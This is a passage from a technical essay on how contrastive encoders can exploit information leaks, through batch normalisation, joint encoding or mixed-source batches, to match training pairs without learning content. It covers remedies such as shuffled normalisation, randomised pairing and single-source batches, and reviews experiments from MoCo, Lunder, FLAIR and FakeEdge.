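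With negatives from the same batch, the signature still leaves 32 candidates. The eight processors act like the eight websites in the earlier example, so the saving is again ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Splitting a batch evenly over *G* processors allows a saving of ln *G*, so the potential leak grows as training runs get larger. Chen and colleagues, who took their negatives from the same batch, used between 32 and 128 processor cores, and with 128 the saving could reach 4.85 nats. They too warned that a model could exploit the leak to match pairs better without improving its vectors.

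### Shuffling step by step

Shuffled batch normalisation has six steps:

1. Make two crops of each of the 256 images, and list the anchors and the positives in the same order.
2. Split the anchors over the 8 processors in their original order. Each processor encodes its 32 anchors and normalises them together.
3. Put the positives in a random order and split them over the processors.
4. Encode the positives, with each processor normalising its own 32.
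5. Return the positives to their original order, so that each one lines up with its anchor again.
6. Compute the loss as usual, with the true partners as the targets.

Shuffling weakens the signature but doesn't completely erase it. Of the 31 images that share a group with the anchor, an average of 3.8 end up in the positive's group by chance, compared with all 31 without shuffling. The positive's group also contains the anchor's own image. Groups in the queue normally contain none of these images, so the positive's group still slightly resembles the anchor's.

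### Training without the shuffling

He and colleagues tested shuffling by training MoCo with and without it and tracking two kinds of accuracy. The first was accuracy on the training task, or how often the encoder picked the true partner out of all the candidates. The second was accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs, using a classifier that labels each photograph according to its nearest neighbours among the vectors.

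Without shuffling, training accuracy quickly passed 99.9%, while validation accuracy soon began to fall. The published curves cover the first 80 passes through the training images, and longer training widened the gap. This pattern can have other causes, but the runs with and without shuffling differed in no other way.

Two variants of the system help narrow down the explanation. One draws its negatives from the same batch and showed the same pattern. The other uses a memory bank, which stores a vector for every image in the dataset and supplies both positives and negatives. Its positives come from earlier batches, so they don't share statistics with their anchors, and He and colleagues report that this variant avoids the problem without shuffling.

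The result for negatives from the same batch is harder to explain by the group signature alone. In a batch of 256, an encoder that recognised only the group would guess among 32 candidates and be right about 3% of the time. To do much better, it must also distinguish images within a group. It might do this by their content, since picking one photograph out of 32 is fairly easy, or by a finer trace that each image leaves in the statistics. The training curves don't show which it does.

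### Image patches, speech and surgical video

Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2020) had the same difficulty with different data in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They cut each image into overlapping patches and trained a network to predict the lower patches using only the upper ones. Batch normalisation can let the network get around this restriction, because it mixes information from all the patches. They found that it harmed the vectors of large models, and suggested this leakage as the reason. Layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from one sample at a time, raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

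In *Unsupervised Pretraining Transfers Well Across Languages*, Rivière, Joulin and colleagues (2020) used van den Oord and colleagues' task of recognising how a recording continues. Training was unstable and sometimes ended in poor solutions. They attributed this to batch normalisation leaking information between past and future, and replaced it with layer normalisation. They measured how often the vectors failed to place two examples of one speech sound closer together than examples of different sounds. This error fell from 13.0% to 12.0% for examples from different speakers, and from 9.6% to 8.7% for examples from the same speaker.

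Shuffling isolates the leak better than either experiment does. Replacing batch normalisation removes the shared statistics but also changes training in other ways, and either effect could explain a gain of this size.

Rivoir and colleagues came closer to observing the leak, though in a task without contrastive training. They trained networks to predict, from video of an operation, how long it would be until the surgeon used a given instrument. Each batch was a single sequence of 256 frames, a little over four minutes of video. When the network normalised with batch statistics, its predictions for early frames improved immediately if the instrument appeared later in the same batch. This was probably because the instrument's appearance raised the batch average for features that respond to it, which lowered their normalised values in every earlier frame.

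With fixed statistics, as in real use, the network's average error was 88 seconds, though this varied widely between training runs. The same kind of network trained with frozen statistics throughout had an error of 63 seconds. Rivoir and colleagues caution that the leak may not explain the entire difference.

### Paired batches in supervised training

Networks trained on labels can also exploit batch statistics, and in supervised training it is easier to control what information the batch leaks. In *Batch Renormalization*, Ioffe (2017) trained an ImageNet classifier on batches of 32 images, two from each of 16 randomly chosen classes, so each image shared its label with one other in the batch. The table gives his results.

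| Training batches | Statistics used in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | Fixed averages | 78.3% |
| Two images per class | Fixed averages | 67% |
| Two images per class | Those of test batches that also have two images per class | 76.5% |
| Two images per class, with each pair split between two normalisation groups | Fixed averages | 77.4% |
| Two images per class, with batch renormalisation | Fixed averages | 78.5% |

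The network classified images much better when they were paired, as they had been in training. Splitting each pair between two normalisation groups recovered most of the lost accuracy, two years before He and colleagues used a similar method for contrastive pairs. Batch renormalisation, which corrects each batch's statistics using long-run averages, recovered all of it.

The network might have done badly with fixed averages because it was trained with batch statistics, whether or not it had learned to use the other image of the same class in the batch. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, repeated the experiment with a different network and also tested it with batch statistics on batches of randomly chosen images. It did badly on these too, and did well only when the test batches had two images per class. The switch to fixed averages therefore can't be the whole explanation,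 because the network had come to depend on the pairing.

Wu and Johnson also found the problem in a more realistic system, Mask R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions of an image and then classifies each one. They added batch normalisation to the second stage. With one image per processor, all the regions in a normalisation group came from the same image, so the statistics used to normalise each region contained information about the rest of the scene.

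| Normalisation in the second stage | Images per processor | Statistics used in testing | Box average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 1 | Fixed averages | 30.7 |
| Batch | 1 | Those of the test image | 41.5 |
| Batch | 2 | Fixed averages | 40.1 |
| Batch, with regions shuffled between processors | 1 | Fixed averages | 41.7 |
| Synchronised over all processors | – | Fixed averages | 41.7 |
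| None | 2 | – | 41.1 |

Shuffling raised average precision, which measures how accurately the detector finds and labels objects, from 30.7 to 41.7. Each figure is the mean of three runs. Putting two images on each processor also improved the score, which shows how much the result depends on a hardware setting that few people would consider part of the model.

The 11 points are best read as an upper limit on the harm from leakage. Shuffling mixes regions from many images, which also brings the training statistics closer to the fixed averages used in testing, and part of the gain may come from this better match. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) makes this plausible. In its experiments with batches of 128 images drawn from only four categories, a correction applied only at test time reduced the error rate by 20%. The same objection doesn't apply to MoCo's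 training accuracy of over 99.9%, because it was measured during training, when the fixed averages aren't used.

### Other ways to normalise

Shuffling is one of several remedies. Chen and colleagues used synchronised batch normalisation, which combines the statistics from all the processors so that every sample in the batch is normalised with the same mean and variance. This works well when the negatives come from the same batch, because a signature that all the candidates share can't identify a sample's partner.

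Computing the normalisation statistics over the whole batch should prevent leakage less well with a queue, since the true partner is the only candidate from the current batch and those statistics could single it out. The signal would be fainter, though, because averages over 256 independent images vary about 2.8 times less from batch to batch than averages over 32.

Another approach is to compute the statistics from one sample at a time, which prevents this leakage completely. Layer normalisation computes them over all the features of a sample, group normalisation over subsets of the features, and instance normalisation over each feature separately.

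Cai, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Moving Average Normalization for Self-supervised and Semi-supervised Learning*, proposed a remedy that uses MoCo's two encoders. The anchors' encoder keeps ordinary batch normalisation. The positives' encoder uses a slow running average of the other encoder's statistics, updated at each step by

$$\mu' \leftarrow m\mu' + (1-m)\mu$$

with $m$ at 0.999, and likewise for the variance. The current batch has almost no effect on these values, so a positive no longer carries the signature of its group.

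Cai and colleagues compared the remedies within MoCo. They trained each version for 100 passes through ImageNet, then trained a linear classifier on the vectors using 10% of the labels.

| Normalisation of anchors | Normalisation of positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Batch | 52.5% |
| Synchronised | Synchronised | 53.3% |
| Batch | Shuffled batch | 54.4% |
| Batch | Moving average | 55.8% |
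| Group | Group | 49.3% |
| Instance | Instance | 46.5% |

Synchronised normalisation did worse than shuffling, as expected with a queue, though a difference of about one point is weak evidence. More surprisingly, group and instance normalisation (the last two rows) did worse than ordinary batch normalisation, even though only batch normalisation leaks information between samples. Batch normalisation evidently helps training in ways that can outweigh the harm from the shortcut, which is a good reason to try regrouping the samples before removing the layer.

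The leak also reduces accuracy much less here than the original ablation might suggest: leaving out the shuffling lowered it by only 1.9 points. Cai and colleagues used a later version of MoCo, with different image distortions and a different output stage, which may have made the signature less useful or the content easier to learn. The damage seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training setup.

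Moving averages had the largest advantage over shuffling when labels were scarce. After 200 passes, they raised accuracy from 43.2% to 48.9% with 1% of the labels, but only from 67.5% to 67.7% with all of them. They also made the training task harder, with a higher loss and fewer correct matches than under shuffling. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a sign that moving averages prevent this shortcut more thoroughly, which is consistent with the small overlap between groups that remains after shuffling. But their method was also meant to fix a mismatch between the slowly changing weights of the positives' encoder and its rapidly changing batch statistics, so the gain can't be attributed to reduced leakage alone.

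The remedies also differ in how much communication they require between processors. Synchronised normalisation makes the processors exchange statistics at every normalisation layer. Shuffling needs fewer exchanges, but each one moves more data, so Wu and Johnson found that neither method is generally faster. Moving averages need no exchange.

### Why this case is well supported, and what remains inferred

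The batch normalisation formula shows how information can leak between samples, and the toy task confirms that a network can learn to use it. For most other pairing cues, researchers have to guess what an encoder might be using. Shuffling is also an unusually precise remedy because it changes only which samples share statistics and keeps the layer, the data and the loss the same. A large change in the results is therefore hard to attribute to anything else.

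A related case shows why that precision matters. BYOL trains an encoder to predict one view of an image from another without negatives. Nothing in its loss obviously stops the encoder from giving every image the same vector. One hypothesis was that batch normalisation prevented this by leaking information about the other images in the batch, which would then act as hidden negatives. *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (2020) refuted this hypothesis by replacing batch normalisation with a scheme that uses no batch statistics, with which BYOL still reached 73.9% accuracy.

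The mechanism in MoCo remains an inference too. He and colleagues write only that leakage is "possibly" the reason for the failure and that their experiments "suggest" a signature. Their evidence is a set of training curves, which show that sharing statistics matters but not what the encoder does with them. A more direct test would be whether a simple classifier can tell which vectors from a network trained without shuffling came from the same normalisation group. If it could, and if shuffling removed that ability, there would be direct evidence of the signature.

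### Shared computation in newer encoders

Batch normalisation is less common than it was in 2019. Language models generally use layer normalisation. Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many image systems, typically contain no batch normalisation, as Rivoir and colleagues note. But MoCo is still in use, and *Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) builds on it with a convolutional encoder. Any encoder of this kind that includes batch normalisation still needs shuffling or one of the other remedies.

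Other designs can link samples without normalisation. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router sends each piece of the input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Samples remain separate if the routing depends only on the piece itself. But if each expert can process only a limited number of pieces per batch, one sample can take a place that another would have had, which makes the second sample's vector depend on the rest of the batch. An encoder that takes other documents from a collection as input before encoding a new one makes the new document's vector depend on them by design.

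This can produce a pairing cue if a question and its answer are encoded with the same set of background documents while the other candidates have different sets. The model can then match the pair by their shared background. If the whole batch has the same background, it can't help to identify the partner. These are predictions from the mechanism, as the experiments with MoCo tested only batch normalisation.

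You can check for a channel between samples without retraining the encoder by encoding the same item twice, with different companions in the batch each time. The encoder should be in training mode, with random elements such as dropout switched off. If the two vectors are identical for many items and many sets of companions, there is no sign of a channel. If they differ, a channel exists, and comparing training runs, as He and colleagues did, can show whether the encoder relies on it.

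## Leakage through joint encoding, and randomised pairing

A joint encoder links the two items it processes together, and in contrastive training this link can reveal which items are partners. The link is far more direct than the one in batch normalisation, which connects samples only through a mean and a variance.

### An encoder that averages its inputs

Suppose a joint encoder computes a vector for each of its two items separately, then outputs the average of the two vectors for both items. Any two items encoded together then have identical vectors, with a cosine similarity of 1. Items encoded in different passes have the averages of different pairs, which are usually much less similar.

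If every question is encoded together with its own answer, this encoder solves the contrastive task almost perfectly. With 256 pairs, a temperature of 0.05 and similarities of about 0 off the diagonal, its loss is less than a millionth of a nat. The ordinary vectors don't have to represent meaning, and the encoder would work even with random weights, as long as different texts had different vectors.

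The same encoder can't measure whether an answer fits a question. If you encode "How long do I boil an egg?" together with "Give two months' notice", the similarity is again 1, because the score depends only on whether the two texts were encoded in the same pass. An encoder that processes each text separately can't use this shortcut.

### Cross-graph attention in Tree Matching Networks

Lunder's Tree Matching Network is a joint encoder for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The network represents each sentence as a dependency tree, with words as nodes and labelled links for the grammatical relations between them. In "The dog chased a ball", for example, one link marks "dog" as the subject of "chased" and another marks "ball" as its object. Each word starts as a list of 804 numbers, of which 768 come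 from BERT, a pretrained language model, and the rest encode the word's part of speech and features such as tense.

The network then runs five rounds of updates. In each round, words first exchange information along the links of their own tree. Cross-graph attention then compares each word with all the words of the other sentence. If $h_i$ is the vector of a word and the $h_j$ are the vectors of the words in the other sentence, the attention weights are

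$$a_{j \to i} = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_i, h_j))}{\sum_{k} \exp(\text{sim}(h_i, h_k))}$$

and the result of the comparison is

$$\mu_i = h_i - \sum_j a_{j \to i}\, h_j$$

The sum is a weighted average of the other sentence's words, with most weight on those similar to word $i$. The difference $\mu_i$ is therefore close to zero if the other sentence contains a good match. The network uses $\mu_i$ to update $h_i$. After the last round, it combines the words of each sentence into a single vector of 2,048 numbers.

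This form of attention comes from Li, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Matching Networks for Learning the Similarity of Graph Structured Objects*. They designed it to make the vectors of two graphs more different if the graphs don't match. But the same quantities can also produce something close to the averaging encoder. Subtracting half of $\mu_i$ from the word's own vector gives

$$h_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(h_i + \sum_j a_{j \to i}\, h_j\Big)$$

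which is the midpoint between the word and its match. Take two one-word sentences with the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 2). The differences are (4, −2) and (−4, 2), and both words move to (2, 1). In longer sentences, if attention spreads evenly over the words, the average word of each sentence likewise moves to the midpoint between the two original averages. The network learns its own update rule, so training could lead it towards a rule of this kind if that lowered the loss.

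### Randomised pairing on a batch of four

Lunder tried to prevent this by changing which items go through together. For the four questions and answers used earlier, a random draw might give this arrangement:

| Question | Answer in the same pass | Target in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "How long do I boil an egg?" | "Give two months' notice" | "Seven minutes" |
| "Why does my loop never end?" | "Increment the counter" | "Increment the counter" |
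| "Can I leave my lease early?" | "Water it less" | "Give two months' notice" |
| "Why is my cactus turning brown?" | "Seven minutes" | "Water it less" |

Four passes produce eight vectors. The training program returns them to their original order, computes all sixteen similarities and applies the usual loss. The next batch has a new random arrangement. Like shuffled batch normalisation, randomised pairing changes only which samples share a computation.

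In this draw, the question about the loop is paired with its own answer by chance. A random arrangement contains one such match on average, regardless of batch size.

The averaging encoder still gives a similarity of 1 to the two texts in each pass, but only one of those four cells is now on the diagonal. At a temperature of 0.2, with similarities of 0 elsewhere, its loss is 0.02 nats for the question about the loop and 5.02 for each of the others. The mean is 3.77, compared with 1.39 for random guessing, so training no longer rewards the encoder for averaging.

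### When a shared pass gives nothing away

How well this works depends on how often true partners still share a pass. Call the item that goes through with an anchor its companion, and let $q$ be the probability that the companion is the true partner. Otherwise it is one of the $N-1$ negatives, all equally likely. An encoder that can identify the companion, but knows nothing else, does best by giving it a probability of $q$ and every other candidate a probability of $(1-q)/(N-1)$. The cue is uninformative when these are equal:

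$$q = \frac{1-q}{N-1} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q = \frac{1}{N}$$

Joint encoding must therefore be equally likely for the true partner and for any given negative. A uniformly random arrangement meets this condition exactly. For other values of $q$, the lowest loss that an encoder can reach using only the cue is

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q) \ln \frac{1-q}{N-1}$$

| How often true partners share a pass | Loss in nats, 4 candidates | Loss in nats, 256 candidates |
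|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.10 | 5.54 |
| One time in N | 1.39 | 5.55 |
| 10% of the time | 1.31 | 5.31 |
| 50% of the time | 1.24 | 3.46 |
| 90% of the time | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

If true partners never share a pass, the encoder can rule out the companion as a match. With 256 candidates, that leaves 255 and lowers the loss by only 0.004 nats. In a batch of four, it lowers the loss by 0.29 nats, about a fifth of the chance-level loss. Keeping true partners apart is therefore reasonable only in large batches.

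Pairing them half the time lets the cue cut the loss from 5.55 to 3.46 nats when the task is to choose among 256 candidates. Recognising which of eight websites a text came from would save nearly the same amount. Even at 10%, the companion is 28 times as likely to be the partner as each other candidate. Pairing them half the time would be a fair balance if the task were to label each pair as matched or unmatched.

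Lunder describes the scheme in more than one way. In describing the method, he says he randomised which items were encoded together. In discussing the results, he writes that the companion was "deliberately chosen to be negative". His batches held 256 pairs, so these two versions would differ by only 0.004 nats. But he also writes that items were "not always paired with their positive match", which is true of any $q$ below 1, including values that leave most of the leak in place. Anyone repeating the experiment should record $q$, since the word "randomised" doesn't determine it.

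### What randomised pairing costs

Randomised pairing also leaves the joint encoder few chances to compare true partners. Each round of Lunder's pretraining used 600 batches of 256 pairs. If the arrangement was uniformly random, only about 600 of the 153,600 passes in a round contained a true pair.

In nearly all other passes, the attention compares a text with an unrelated companion. The loss then compares the resulting vector with vectors from other passes. The companion's content has no bearing on which candidate is the text's partner, so any trace of it in the vector is noise. In principle, the encoder achieves the lowest loss by ignoring the companion and encoding each text independently. Randomised pairing can therefore remove the shortcut without teaching the encoder to compare texts, which was the reason for using a joint encoder.

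A joint encoder trained this way has to learn to compare texts at a later stage. Lunder's models could do so because their training ended with labelled sentence pairs. Those pairs include entailments, contradictions and unrelated statements, so a model can't infer the label from two sentences sharing a pass.

### Results on natural language inference

Lunder tested the models on SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. He trained a joint and an independent version of both a tree model and a BERT model. The tree models had about 36 million parameters and the BERT models about 41 million. He trained all four first on pairs of similar questions and on product questions with their answers, then on SNLI. Only the joint versions used randomised pairing.

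The paper's conclusion gives higher accuracies than its results section for three of the models, though their order is the same.

| Model | Encoding | Accuracy in the conclusion | Accuracy in the results section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree Matching | Joint | 75.20% | 60.70% |
| Tree Embedding | Independent | 57.57% | About 51% |
| BERT Embedding | Independent | 45.78% | About 40% |
| BERT Matching | Joint | 35.38% | 35.38% |

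BERT Matching predicted "entailment" for every test pair, so its accuracy was 35.38%, the share of entailments in the test set.

Lunder concludes that tree models cope well with randomised pairing and that BERT doesn't. To support this, he compares BERT Matching, which used randomised pairing, with BERT Embedding, which didn't need it. But only BERT Matching had cross-attention, which could also explain the difference. He trained no joint encoder with true partners kept together, so his results can't show whether a leak would have occurred, whether randomised pairing prevented it, or whether randomised pairing harmed BERT.

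He offers two other explanations for the failure. One is that the cross-attention he added to BERT had no learned weights of its own and may have disrupted the rest of the network. The other is that the model had too little pretraining.

The way Lunder turned similarities into labels could also be responsible. He fixed the thresholds in advance, counting a similarity above 0.33 as entailment, one below −0.33 as contradiction, and anything between as neutral. If BERT Matching gave entailments a similarity of 0.9 and contradictions 0.5, it would have learned to tell them apart, but both would still have been labelled entailment. Checking whether entailments tend to have higher similarities than contradictions would settle this without further training.

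The failure also resembles the shortcut. Under these thresholds, answering "entailment" every time means that any two sentences encoded together had a similarity above 0.33, as they would with the averaging encoder. Perhaps true partners were encoded together more often in pretraining than random pairing would allow. Cross-attention might also draw the two vectors together before the model has learned anything, in which case randomised pairing would stop training from rewarding this tendency but would not remove it. The test results fit both of these explanations and Lunder's.

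The comparison between trees and BERT has another problem. Lunder trained his BERT models from scratch on about 100 million words because he thought a pretrained BERT, which has seen 3.3 billion, would have an unfair advantage. But the tree models took their word vectors from a pretrained BERT, so they had much of that advantage, and their 36 million parameters don't include the roughly 110 million in that BERT. The gap of almost 40 points between the joint models may owe more to these word vectors than to grammar or to robustness against random pairing.

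The two tree models make a fairer comparison because both had the same inputs. The joint version did better by 17.6 points, or by about 10 according to the results section. This suggests that cross-attention helps on SNLI. However, Lunder mentions a training curriculum only for the joint version, which may account for part of the gain.

### Embedding norms and dataset artefacts

As one sign of what the tree models had learned during pretraining, Lunder also looked at how much the norms (lengths) of their embedding vectors varied within a batch. The standard deviation rose from 0.012 to 0.390 in Tree Matching, but only from 0.011 to 0.063 in Tree Embedding. He took the larger rise as a sign that Tree Matching was placing texts at varied distances according to their meaning.

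However, the models compare vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Length therefore doesn't affect the loss, and a spread of vector lengths is weak evidence of how well a model separates texts. The spread may partly reflect sentence length, since the network adds up the vectors of the words in each sentence.

Another sign was that Tree Embedding's training loss kept falling, but its validation loss began to rise after an early minimum. Over the same run, the average similarity of true pairs rose from about 0.015 to about 0.25, while that of negatives stayed near zero. Lunder suggests that the model was overfitting to dataset artefacts instead of learning how the texts relate.

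Tree Embedding is an independent encoder, so this can't be evidence of a leak through joint encoding. The rising validation loss is also more typical of a model memorising its training examples than of one learning a shortcut. A cue such as a website's format would normally occur in validation data from the same collection, so learning it would lower both training and validation loss.

The same reasoning applies to Tree Matching, whose validation loss fell steadily. If true partners had shared passes in both training and validation, the leak would have lowered both losses. The fall in validation loss is therefore evidence against a leak only if Lunder also randomised the pairing in validation.

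### The missing half of a two-by-two experiment

Lunder's joint models fill one column of the experiment that would test his explanation.

| Model | True partners share a pass | Randomised pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Tree Matching | Not trained | 75.20% |
| BERT Matching | Not trained | 35.38% |

The two missing models should use the same data, learning rates and curriculum as their counterparts. Lunder's models took 10 to 14 days each on a single graphics card, so training both missing models once would take three to four weeks. Training all four models again with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

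If the leak is real, the models in the left column should reach a very low contrastive loss in pretraining, then do much worse on held-out items that are encoded in random pairs. If the leak also prevents them from learning content, they should do worse on SNLI than the models in the right column. If randomised pairing caused BERT's failure, BERT Matching should improve when true partners stay together. If it still predicts "entailment" every time, the cause is probably its cross-attention, its pretraining or the thresholds.

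It would be best to measure the models straight after pretraining as well as on SNLI, because later training could repair or hide the damage. Lunder proposes a related experiment that leaves out the contrastive pretraining. If that made little difference to SNLI accuracy, the way he paired items during pretraining couldn't matter much either.

The tree and BERT models can have different inputs when the question is how pairing affects each of them. Testing whether trees are more robust than BERT would require either both models or neither to start from pretrained word vectors.

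### A controlled test with images and captions

A model that combines images with text provides better evidence about the leak. *FLAIR* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses separate encoders for images and captions, followed by one joint step. The image encoder produces a vector for every patch of the image. The joint step then takes a weighted average of these vectors, using the caption's vector to set the weights. A caption about a truck should give most weight to the patches that show the truck, so the same image has a different vector for every caption. The caption's vector doesn't depend on the image.

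In training, a positive is an image vector computed by weighting the image's patches with its own caption, then compared with that same caption. There are several kinds of negative, because the caption used for weighting, the caption used for comparison, or both can come from another image. Xiao and colleagues trained a model with each kind and tested each model on MS-COCO's captioned photographs. The table shows how often the right image or caption came first in a search.

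| Caption that weights the patches | Caption in the comparison | Training loss | Right image first | Right caption first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another image's | The same one | 0.68 | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| The image's own | Another image's | 1.53 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Another image's | The image's own | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The image's own | A different caption of the same image | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
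| Another image's | A third image's | 5.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second row is closest to a joint encoder that only ever processes an image with its own caption. The loss compares the result with captions from the rest of the batch. The right image came first in 2.4% of searches, well above the 0.02% expected by chance among 5,000 images but only a tenth of the score in the first row.

In the first row, the model also encodes mismatched images and captions together. For both positives and negatives, the caption in the comparison is the one that weighted the image patches. The model therefore can't tell positives from negatives by checking whether the two captions are the same, and has to use the image.

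The third row is the clearest example of a shortcut. The positive and the negative both compare the same image with the same caption, and differ only in which caption weighted the image patches. A model can tell them apart by checking whether the weighting caption matches the compared caption, without using the image. The training loss of the model in this row fell to zero, but its searches were no better than chance.

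The same check should have solved the task in the last row, but the loss there stayed high. Xiao and colleagues suggest that negatives drawn from three different images add noise. They may be right, but then the shortcut alone doesn't explain every failure in the table.

Their searches also combined every image with every caption, and only the model in the first row had been trained that way. The other models were tested on combinations absent from their training, which must explain some of the gap. Still, this is the closest existing test of the leak in a contrastive model, and it shows that the choice of what to encode together can decide whether training works at all. It doesn't test randomised pairing, because every positive in the experiment used the image's own caption.

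DreamLIP, an earlier system, trained partly on negatives of the kind in the third row. It still retrieved images and captions well, probably because its loss also compared whole images with text. But it was very poor at linking words to regions of an image, averaging 0.7 out of 100 on five tests, compared with 6.4 for a standard model trained on the same 30 million images and 25.8 for FLAIR. Xiao and colleagues attribute DreamLIP's low scores to the choice of negatives, though the systems also differ in other ways.

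### The same leak in graphs

Networks that predict missing links in a graph, such as citations between papers, have a similar problem. They compute a vector for each node by passing messages along the graph's links. In training, positive pairs are linked nodes, which exchange messages directly, and negative pairs are unlinked nodes, which don't. When the network has to predict a missing link, the two nodes don't exchange messages directly, even if the link is real.

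*FakeEdge* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2022) removed the difference by either adding a link between the two nodes in every pair or removing it in every pair. The table gives results for a graph convolutional network on two of the paper's eleven datasets. The measure is AUC, the chance that a true link scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Link between the two nodes | Cora | Router |
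|---|---|---|
| Only if it exists in the training graph | 84.92% | 60.72% |
| Always present | 91.94% | 95.96% |
| Always absent | 92.01% | 96.05% |

It made almost no difference whether the link was always present or always absent. The important thing was to treat positives and negatives the same way, which is also the condition for a shared pass to be uninformative. The network improved on all eleven datasets. WalkPool, which already computes part of its result both with and without the link, gained nothing on Cora.

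Dong and colleagues also tested the vectors directly, by training a small classifier to tell the vectors of true links in the training set from those of true links in the test set. The classifier did this easily with the original network's vectors, but struggled once all pairs were treated the same way. He and colleagues didn't run a direct test like this for batch statistics.

This task differs from contrastive training, and part of the harm comes from the change between training and testing. But the comparison changes only the link between the two nodes, and covers eleven datasets with ten random splits of each. Lunder's experiment includes no equivalent comparison.

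### Encoding and scoring the negatives too

Randomised pairing gives true partners and negatives the same small chance of sharing a pass. Another way to treat them equally is to jointly encode every pair the model scores, including the wrong ones. Each score then comes from a single pass, and the averaging encoder would give every pair a similarity of 1, so the scores would not help find the true partner.

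Li, Gu and colleagues trained the original Graph Matching Networks on pairs labelled similar or dissimilar, or on triplets in which one graph is closer to a second than to a third. For a triplet, the network encodes the first graph once with the second and once with the third. Training then adjusts the weights until the first graph is closer to the second than to the third by some margin.

They tested this on computer programs, where the task was to recognise the same function after different compilers had processed it. The joint encoder chose the right member of a triplet 99.18% of the time, compared with 97.83% for an independent encoder. On three-dimensional shapes the scores were closer, at 98.80% and 98.70%. A shared pass couldn't reveal the answer in either test, so the gains most likely come from the detailed comparison that joint encoding allows.

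Polis and Ilin (2021) used the same approach for handwritten characters in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*. Their model processes two images together and predicts whether they show the same character. They sampled matched and mismatched pairs for training and gave both kinds about equal weight in the loss. Given one example of each of 20 unfamiliar characters, the model identified new drawings with 97.5% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for people.

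A full table for 256 pairs, however, needs 65,536 passes, compared with 256 for randomised pairing. Testing also takes one pass per combination, so Polis and Ilin needed 400 passes to match 20 drawings with 20 characters. Li, Gu and colleagues recommend narrowing down a large collection with an independent encoder, then reranking the few remaining candidates with a joint encoder.

Training can save passes in much the same way. *Align before Fuse* (2021) describes an image-and-text model with independent encoders followed by a joint one. The contrastive loss uses only the independent encoders, so none of its vectors depend on the item they are paired with. The joint encoder has a separate task, labelling image-caption pairs as matched or unmatched. It processes each true pair, each image with one wrong caption, and each caption with one wrong image. For a batch of 256, this takes 768 passes,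 a little over 1% of the full table.

The model is more likely to pick wrong items that its independent encoders score as similar, because a caption about football is too easy to reject for a photograph of a kitchen. *GRIT-VLP* (2022), which builds on the same design, notes that how well the matching task works depends on the quality of these negatives.

The contrastive and matching tasks can share one network. In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) process images and text with the same attention layers but apply a different mask for each task. A mask blocks attention between chosen parts of the input. For the contrastive loss, it stops the image and text from attending to each other "to avoid information leak". For the matching task, it lets them attend to each other, so the model encodes each pair jointly, whether matched or mismatched.

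FLAIR limits computation by making the joint step small. The image and text encoders run once per item, and only the patch weighting has to run again for each combination. Tree Matching uses cross-attention in all five rounds, so a new companion means repeating almost the whole computation.

The contrastive loss in *Pair-Level Supervised Contrastive Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2022) also avoids the problem, without a full table. The method gives each pair of sentences a single vector, computed with cross-attention. The loss draws together pairs with the same label, such as two contradictions, and pushes apart pairs with different labels. Every vector comes from a joint pass, so sharing a pass doesn't distinguish positives from negatives. The method needs only one pass per pair, but it requires labels, which Lunder's question-and-answer data don't have.

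## Batches that mix data sources, speakers or recording sessions

An encoder that processes each item alone, without batch normalisation, has neither of the leaks described so far. It can still learn a shortcut if the batch mixes items from sources that look different, because recognising the source rules out most of the negatives. The usual remedy is to fill each batch from a single source.

### How an encoder can recognise the source

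Most text encoders train on many datasets, and each dataset has its own way of forming pairs. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2024) trained *Ruri*, a set of Japanese text encoders, on 14 kinds of pair. Some match a section title with a paragraph from Wikipedia, some match a headline with a news article, and some match a sentence with another that follows from it. If a batch mixed all of these, an encoder that detected only the length and type of a text could reject every paragraph and article as a match for a single-sentence anchor.

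Labels that developers add on purpose can have the same effect. Nussbaum and colleagues put a prefix such as "clustering" or "classification" in front of every text to indicate the task. When the two items of a pair have a similar structure, both get the same prefix. In a mixed batch, an encoder could use the prefix alone to rule out all candidates from other kinds of task.

Recognising the source helps most when the source is rare. If a source supplies a share $p$ of a large batch, an encoder that recognises only the source lowers the loss for its anchors by $-\ln p$ nats. The average saving over all sources is

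$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

which for eight equal sources gives the ln 8 calculated earlier. Real collections are less even. Merrick, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Arctic-Embed*, trained text encoders for search on 308 million pairs, of which 71% came from web search. If all of that counted as one source, recognising it in a mixed batch of 16,384 would lower the loss from 9.70 nats to only 9.36. For a source with a 1% share, the loss would fall to 5.10, because only about 164 candidates would remain. The shortcut is therefore most tempting for the small, specialised datasets that developers often add to make a model more versatile.

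### Single-source batches step by step

Filling batches from one source takes only a change to the program that loads the data:

1. Keep the datasets separate instead of shuffling them together.
2. At each training step, choose one dataset at random, for example with a probability proportional to its size.
3. Draw all N pairs of the batch from that dataset. If several processors pool their candidates, they must all use the same dataset at that step.
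4. Encode the pairs and compute the usual loss, so that all N − 1 negatives come from the anchor's own dataset.
5. Choose again for the next step.

The encoder trains on the same pairs as before, but they are grouped into different batches. By Proposition 2 of Robinson and colleagues, an ideal encoder would now suppress information about the source.

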